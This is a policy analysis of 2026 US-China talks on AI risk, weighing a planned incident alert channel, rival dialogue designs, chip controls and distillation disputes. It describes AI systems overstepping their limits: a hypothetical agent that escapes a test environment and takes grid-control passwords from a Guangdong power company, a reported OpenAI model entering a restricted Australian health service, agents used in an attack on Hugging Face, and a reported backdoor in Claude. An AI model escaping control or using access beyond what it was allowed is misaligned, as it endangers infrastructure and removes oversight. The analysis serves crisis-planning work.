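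Both governments supported the dialogue but disagreed about global AI governance. Guo said on September 28 that China wanted to continue the dialogue while giving the UN a central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Kratsios also supported the dialogue, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but he still objected to global governance, as he had at the Security Council. The two governments can run an alert line without settling this disagreement, but it would matter more if China later proposed bringing the UN into the arrangement.

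### What only Bessent has reported

Most of what is known about the dialogue's content comes from Bessent. On November 10 he told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a nonprofit group in New York, that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always match.

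If the dialogue covered testing, its work would be close to that of the safety institute network, which does not include China. But Bessent was describing what the United States expected, and China had not listed testing as a subject. He did not say which institutions would take part or whether they would compare test results.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report does not mention model testing or the incident channel.

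Bessent gave CNBC a more dramatic account the next day, saying that the presidents had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

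The first version could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the order to start an attack. Any of them would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but the Chinese account of the meeting includes none of them. China's UN ambassador had told the Security Council in September that humans must keep the final decision over military AI, so Beijing may well have agreed to something similar in Shenzhen. But without an agreed text, it is impossible to tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he thought he was making an agreement.

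Both governments have confirmed the dialogue, its broad scope, the plan for an exchange in November and the intention to create an incident channel. Bessent is the only source for the exchange of testing methods and the agreement on military decisions. He was closely involved and had no obvious reason to invent either, but he was presenting his own negotiations to an American audience.

It is unclear whether the November exchange was a separate meeting from the Shenzhen summit. The governments had not announced a date for it by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation there may have been the exchange. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese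 foreign ministry's account of the summit described no specific safety mechanism.

The presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In late November, Reuters expected them to deal with unresolved tariff issues there and did not mention AI. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Any progress on AI in Miami is therefore more likely to come from a side meeting between the two presidents than from the summit's statement.

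### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found that public statements left out who would staff the channel, which incidents would have to be reported, and what either side should do after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this privately. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also could not determine how much information an alert would contain.

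Suppose that on a Saturday evening an AI company in California discovers that an agent has escaped from a test environment. The agent has broken into several outside networks, including one at a power company in Guangdong. It has not damaged anything there, but it has found passwords for systems that control the electricity supply. It is Sunday morning in China, and the power company's engineers can see an intrusion coming from American computers.

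#### Who answers

The California company calls the US government, but the September statements do not specify which office would contact China. The Treasury negotiated the channel, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, and the White House would want to approve a message about an American system inside a Chinese power network. On the Chinese side, the alert might go to He's office, the foreign ministry or the internet regulator. The agent can use the passwords while officials look for the right person to contact.

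A staffed line may not be enough either. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The two countries already had the equipment and had agreed on its purpose, so the failure was probably political. Officials on the AI channel would need permission to answer during a crisis without first asking their leaders.

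The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. That could help if Chinese commanders thought the intrusion was an attack, but it also raises the question of who calls first, and the officials on both lines would have to give the same account of events.

#### When to report

At 6 p.m. the company knows that its agent has escaped, but not how far it has gone. If governments have to report only incidents that cause damage, the United States could stay silent until the power fails in Guangdong. But requiring them to report every escape might produce so many warnings about minor events that the other side stops treating them as urgent.

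An incident in June 2026 shows how hard the line is to draw. An OpenAI model gained access without permission to parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The intrusion sounds serious, but it apparently did little harm. If it had happened in China, one official might have reported it immediately, while another might have left the company to deal with it.

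In New York, Bessent had proposed notification of incidents that could affect national security. The September statements refer only to incidents, and in November he spoke of serious ones. A duty officer could not use any of these descriptions to decide whether to notify the other government. A clearer rule could depend on the type of event rather than on proven harm. For example, each government might have to give warning whenever one of its developers lost control of a system that had reached critical infrastructure in the other country, a test the Guangdong case would meet immediately.

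Under such a rule, a government could still pass on a warning only if the company had told it about the incident. The September statements do not require developers to report incidents to their own governments.

#### What happens next

Now suppose the Americans send the alert within an hour. The engineers in Guangdong need to know which accounts and computers the agent is using, and how to lock it out without cutting off power. American officials may hesitate to tell them, because a full description could reveal what the model can do and help China improve its own cyberattacks. If the channel has no minimum standard for what an alert must contain, they could meet their obligation by saying only that an incident is under way, which would alarm Beijing without helping anyone stop the agent.

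China's government might suspect that the accident was a cover story for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has raised the same danger. An alert would reduce this risk only if China had some reason to believe it.

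The two governments could agree in advance on what each would do if a developer lost control of an AI system. The developer's government could promise to help stop the system and to provide records of its actions, with sensitive details removed. The other could promise to share what it finds in its own networks and to wait for an agreed period before retaliating. Deception would still be possible, but a government that used the channel to disguise an attack would have to produce false records and keep them consistent with what the victim could see.

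#### A model nobody can switch off

Criminals in another country could download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals in Ohio. The developer could not recall their copy and might not know about the attack. As Bessent described it, China would report a serious incident involving its models, but in this case the United States would have the information first.

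The channel should therefore let the victim ask for help, as well as letting the developer's government give warning. American investigators might ask the Chinese company how the model behaves, or whether it knows of a weakness that would help stop the attack. This would be more a request about a crime than an admission of an accident, and different people would probably need to handle it.

### Competing designs for the dialogue

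MacCarthy and Schonander want technical officials from the two governments to hold regular talks without bargaining. They borrow the term "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each government takes safety measures because it finds them useful, whatever the other does. Their first list of risks covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Officials would compare how they test models for these risks before release and how they reduce the risks. They would leave chip controls and access to American models to other talks. They would not press China to restrict open-weight models, though both sides could discuss how to make such models safer.

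MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July, partly in answer to more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the governments might create a crisis management mechanism and define red lines for subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both too much to expect in the next phase of talks. Two months later the presidents agreed to an incident channel, so Triolo was more accurate on that point, although the governments have still not announced any red lines.

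Kimmel's plan begins with a working group on one or two topics. He asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics from 1 to 5, both for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

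When Kimmel combined the two ratings, AI-aided chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats ranked near the top, along with biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He recommends starting with the weapons threats, because officials can discuss them in technical terms and both governments want to prevent them. His proposed working group would start by sharing information and cooperate more closely if that went well. He also wants the governments to ask companies and researchers for public comments, as the US government did on a new trade board after the Beijing summit.

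A survey of 13 people, most of them from Kimmel's own contacts, cannot predict what the two governments will accept. It also provides little evidence of Beijing's view, since all the former negotiators were American. The survey is still informative because people who have spent years negotiating with China expect much less than those who most want an agreement. Kimmel gives reasons to take the negotiators seriously. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks soon failed, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions.

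The Chinese and American proposals overlap more than the political rhetoric suggests. Writing just before the Beijing summit, Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and asked for work on narrow, shared risks. AI Safety China lists her suggestions as technical exchanges on testing, practice exercises, shared terminology and communication about AI incidents. The two countries could hold the exercises jointly or run the same scenario separately. Using the Guangdong case in such an exercise would quickly show whether both governments had someone ready to answer and the same idea of what to report.

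Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put more emphasis on fairness. She too wanted a limited list of dangerous subjects, including cyberattacks, loss of control and AI's role in nuclear command. But she said China would not accept risk assessments or rules that the United States had defined alone. She also opposed using safety to justify restrictions on open-source models or scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries to take part in AI governance. MacCarthy and Schonander could accept most of this, since they also want to protect open models and avoid one-sided demands. But they would postpone wider membership, which Cai considers a basic principle.

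Unlike the others, Sun would build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Russia, Britain and France, and working out more detailed rules for AI in nuclear systems. His plan has the advantage of starting from something the two governments have already accepted, and Kimmel's former officials also thought nuclear risk was a promising subject. But it would do less to prepare the two governments for an escaped agent or a terrorist with a biological design tool.

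These proposals differ mainly on whether the two governments should promise each other anything. MacCarthy and Schonander have a good case against bargaining over testing. A better test for biological risks is useful to the United States even if China ignores it, and neither side has to trust the other to learn from it. Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

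Parallel action works less well for the incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a commitment to make contact when something urgent happens, but its value depends on what each government expects of the other. A government that admits to losing control of an AI system risks its reputation and may expose its companies' secrets. It has much less reason to admit this if it believes the other government would stay silent in the same position.

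Reciprocity could be a problem. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models, so the United States may at first have more to report than China. American officials could reasonably ask how they would know whether Chinese laboratories had fewer accidents or were just better at keeping them secret.

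## Why US–China talks resumed in 2026: competing explanations

AI systems became more obviously dangerous in the spring of 2026, and Trump and Xi planned to meet four times that year. Both developments could help explain why the United States and China resumed official talks on AI. Another possible explanation is that the two governments lost a shared place to discuss catastrophic risk when the AI summits moved away from safety, drifted apart, and then needed a channel of their own. The summits changed during the same two years in which the governments held no official talks on AI, but the developments of 2026 make it hard to tell whether that change led to the new talks.

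These explanations predict different things about the talks.

| Explanation | Timing | Agenda | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue loss: the summits dropped safety, so the governments needed a direct channel | Talks lapse after the Paris summit of February 2025 and return later | Subjects the summits dropped, such as risk thresholds | The science and technology officials who went to the summits |
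| Capability: new models and incidents made the danger concrete | Talks follow a dangerous model or an accident | Cyberattacks, misuse and escaped agents | Security and technical agencies, with help from AI companies |
| Leader politics: the trade truce and the presidents' meetings made room for AI | Talks stop and start with the wider relationship | Broad, and secondary to trade | The officials who already prepare the leaders' meetings |

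### The summits' change of agenda

The dates are a serious problem for the venue-loss explanation. The gap in talks began after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, about nine months before the Paris summit, while safety was still first on the AI summits' agenda. Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks separately from those summits, in the same month as Bletchley Park, so both governments wanted a direct channel even when they had a summit on safety to attend.

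China may have lost its place earlier, since its name was missing from the Seoul texts and it was outside the safety institute network that ten members launched in November 2024. If so, this explanation implies that the two governments should have needed direct talks most in the second half of 2024, but they let the talks lapse during that period.

The participants also fit poorly with the idea that the talks replaced the summits. China had usually sent a vice minister of science and technology to the summits, but a vice premier responsible for the economy handled AI in New York in September 2026. Beijing did not present the dialogue as a replacement for a wider forum either, since it still wanted the UN at the center of AI governance.

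The summits' move away from safety may still help explain why the talks were bilateral. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so once it wanted to discuss AI risks with China, a direct meeting was the obvious choice. Its position also made it harder for the summits to agree on anything about safety. American policy may therefore have contributed to both the summits' change of focus and the bilateral talks, without one causing the other.

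### Software flaws, cyberattacks and escaped agents

The capability explanation begins with Mythos, which the American developer Anthropic released to a limited group of users in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding serious software flaws. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that banks and other companies had to make urgent repairs, and that the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they did. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expects Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

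On May 6, weeks after the release, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI. The proposed topics, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, were unexpected behavior by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The capability explanation predicts two of these topics. The governments were also discussing an AI hotline.

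American officials openly connected the talks to the new AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that there had just been "a step change in the power of one large language model", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In Beijing, he predicted similar jumps from Google and OpenAI.

Chinese officials were much less specific. When Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue in May, he said that two major AI powers should work together on AI development and governance, but he cited no model or incident. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, believed that the release of Mythos at least partly drove the momentum toward talks. She wrote that China first treated the model as American hype or a pretext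 for restricting Chinese access, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. The worry had some basis, since Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

The danger became harder to dismiss in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Xiao adds that an open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain them. By early September the United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report. The July attack probably made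 Bessent's proposal for an alert system more urgent, but it cannot have prompted the idea, because the hotline was already under discussion in May.

China's interest in cooperating on AI also came months before Mythos. When Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, he named AI as a field with good potential for joint work, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Mythos may still have made Beijing more willing to hold separate talks on AI.

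Bessent argues instead that China is talking because the United States is ahead. In May he told CNBC that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. He repeated the argument in June at the Economic Club of New York, where he called China overtaking the United States the biggest risk in AI, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (*美财长大放厥词*, 2026). His explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the United States was also ahead in 2025, when there were no talks. Beijing also kept talking after July, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. Bessent also had a political reason to make this argument, since talks with a rival are easier to defend at home if they look like a result of American strength.

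### The trade truce and the presidents' meetings

Bloomberg Government's *Xi Calls for Stable Supply Chains After Sealing Trump Truce* (2025) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed in Busan to a one-year truce in their trade war. The two leaders agreed to stay in regular contact and planned four meetings for 2026. Each of the main public steps on AI came at one of these meetings or within days of one.

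Trade negotiators handled most of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, joined Bessent and He Lifeng for the September talks in New York. A Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, had handled the early contacts in the spring. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes using trade teams as practical because they had met often and had a relatively steady channel. In July, however, China had asked for technical rather than political talks and planned to spend a month deciding which ministries to send, according to Quartz.

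The Treasury's role fits both the leader-politics explanation and the capability explanation. David Sacks left his post as White House AI czar for an advisory role in March, and Bessent became the main American voice on AI at the Beijing summit. He told his New York audience in June that he was both a key figure in AI policy and the official mainly responsible for economic relations with China. He was also making sure banks fixed the flaws Mythos had found. Trump could have chosen him to lead the talks for any of these reasons.

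The official texts are better evidence that AI was secondary in May. The White House fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), calls two new boards for trade and investment the cornerstone of the agreement. It covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but never mentions AI. That omission would be very strange if fear of Mythos had been the main reason for the meeting, but less so if AI was a useful addition to a meeting about trade.

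The clearest official Chinese reason for the dialogue also concerns relations with Washington. The two presidents had agreed in Beijing to build what Xi called "constructive strategic stability", and The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the White House adopted his phrase. In September, Guo described exchanges with the United States on AI as integral to that vision, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Officials often describe their diplomacy this way, so the remark does not rule out a more specific worry about cyberattacks.

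Leader politics also explains part of the gap, because the planned second round lapsed after Trump returned to office. However, there was also no second round during Biden's remaining eight months in office after Geneva, even though he met Xi in that time. A presidential meeting can include AI without leading to a dialogue. Xi himself raised the subject in Busan, but the meeting did not produce talks on AI.

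The leaders also seem unlikely to have chosen AI because it was easy. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was much simpler to advance than AI or chip controls. If the presidents had wanted only a quick success, they could have settled for progress on farm trade.

### Chip controls

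The talks face the same obstacles whatever brought them about. The oldest is US controls on advanced chips, which China had already raised in Geneva. In New York in September 2026, Greer said the talks did not cover controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Stanciuc calls these controls the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

The Trump administration had loosened one control by then. From January 2026, it allowed limited sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, on condition that the US government received a share of the revenue and that the chips passed through the United States for testing. By the Beijing summit, Washington had reportedly cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The companies wanted the computing power, but Nvidia had delivered no chips by late May, partly because Chinese officials worried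 about tampering and about depending on American technology. China therefore wants the controls lifted but does not necessarily want to buy everything they restrict.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules again. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because Washington sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up in China. Chinese companies can also rent time on chips abroad, so data centers anywhere in the world now need an American license to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Guo accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and China threatened countermeasures.

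The presidents met and discussed AI despite the new controls. Their governments had already extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027. So far the controls have limited what the two sides can discuss but have not stopped the talks. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the controls could still test how much strain the relationship can take.

American officials also disagree about chip sales. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relying on CNN, reports that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November. When a reporter asked Bessent about the H200 approvals in May, he said he knew nothing about them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, therefore does not control the policy that China most wants to change.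 This makes it easier to keep chips out of the talks, but it also lets another department disrupt the talks at any time.

Experts disagree about whether to link safety talks to export controls, and the news site Domino Theory sets out their positions. McGuire, the former Biden administration official, wants safety talks together with tighter controls, so that the United States has enough of a lead to choose good rules and press China to adopt them. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing. Paul Triolo replies that technical talks become harder when American companies publicly describe Chinese progress as illicit. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact.

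Singer rejects that exchange, and his argument is the better one for the present talks. Although a government can check whether chips have arrived, it cannot easily tell whether a foreign lab has become more careful. Triolo's warning also matters, because a dialogue about testing depends on specialists who are willing to talk to each other.

### Accusations of distillation

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, affects those specialists more directly. Developers commonly distill their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill American ones. Shortly before the Beijing summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The argument grew after Kimi K3's release, when Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese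 AI companies. According to Xiao's summary, China's Ministry of Commerce answered that such proposals showed double standards and "AI hegemonism".

On September 8, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns". Lim and Kok report that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. China called the accusation "groundless". At about the same time, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Less than two weeks later, he was discussing AI safety with He Lifeng in New York.

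The accusation did not prevent that meeting, but it makes some kinds of cooperation much less likely. The United States wanted labs in both countries to share information about cyberattacks. An American company that believes a Chinese competitor has copied its model will not want to explain how it tests that model, and a Chinese company facing possible sanctions also has reasons to say little. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was wary of the dialogue because he expected it to involve theft of intellectual property. Singer suggests it might help if the two sides compared how they organize teams of testers, without sharing the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive information or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into it.

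China is also suspicious of the United States. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then stopped its staff from using Claude. Xiao asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington published the distillation accusation less than two weeks before the New York talks and the chip rule three days before Shenzhen.

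### Which explanation fits best

Leader politics best fits the timing and participants of the talks, and AI capability best fits their agenda. The loss of safety venues explains little, except perhaps why the talks were bilateral. Most likely, the truce and the presidents' meetings gave the two governments regular opportunities to talk, and Mythos led them to use one to discuss AI.

The best evidence for this combination is the difference between Busan and Beijing. Trump and Xi attended both meetings, the trade truce was central to both, and in Busan Xi had already expressed interest in working together on AI. Anthropic released Mythos between the two meetings, and only the Beijing meeting led to a dialogue. But Beijing was also a full state visit with months of preparation, and Bessent had taken a larger role in AI policy by then. A single comparison cannot show which of these changes mattered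 most.

In Busan, Trump said he looked forward to visiting China early in 2026, but the Fudan researchers report that the two sides repeatedly postponed the trip. If he had gone before April, the presidents would have met with a truce in place but before Mythos, and it would be clearer whether leader politics alone could start the dialogue.

The fact that the talks continued does not show why they resumed, and neither do the officials' own statements. The two governments may have kept talking through the distillation accusations and the new chip rule because they wanted to protect the truce, or because AI incidents worried them more than those disputes did. Most of the American explanations come from Bessent alone. Chinese officials rarely explain their reasons in public, so the account of Beijing's alarm over Mythos depends on analysts outside the government.

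The truce runs out on January 10, 2027, a few weeks after the last of the four planned meetings. If AI officials from both countries keep meeting when there is no summit to prepare for, the capability explanation will be stronger. If the AI talks stop when the trade talks do, leader politics will look like the better explanation.
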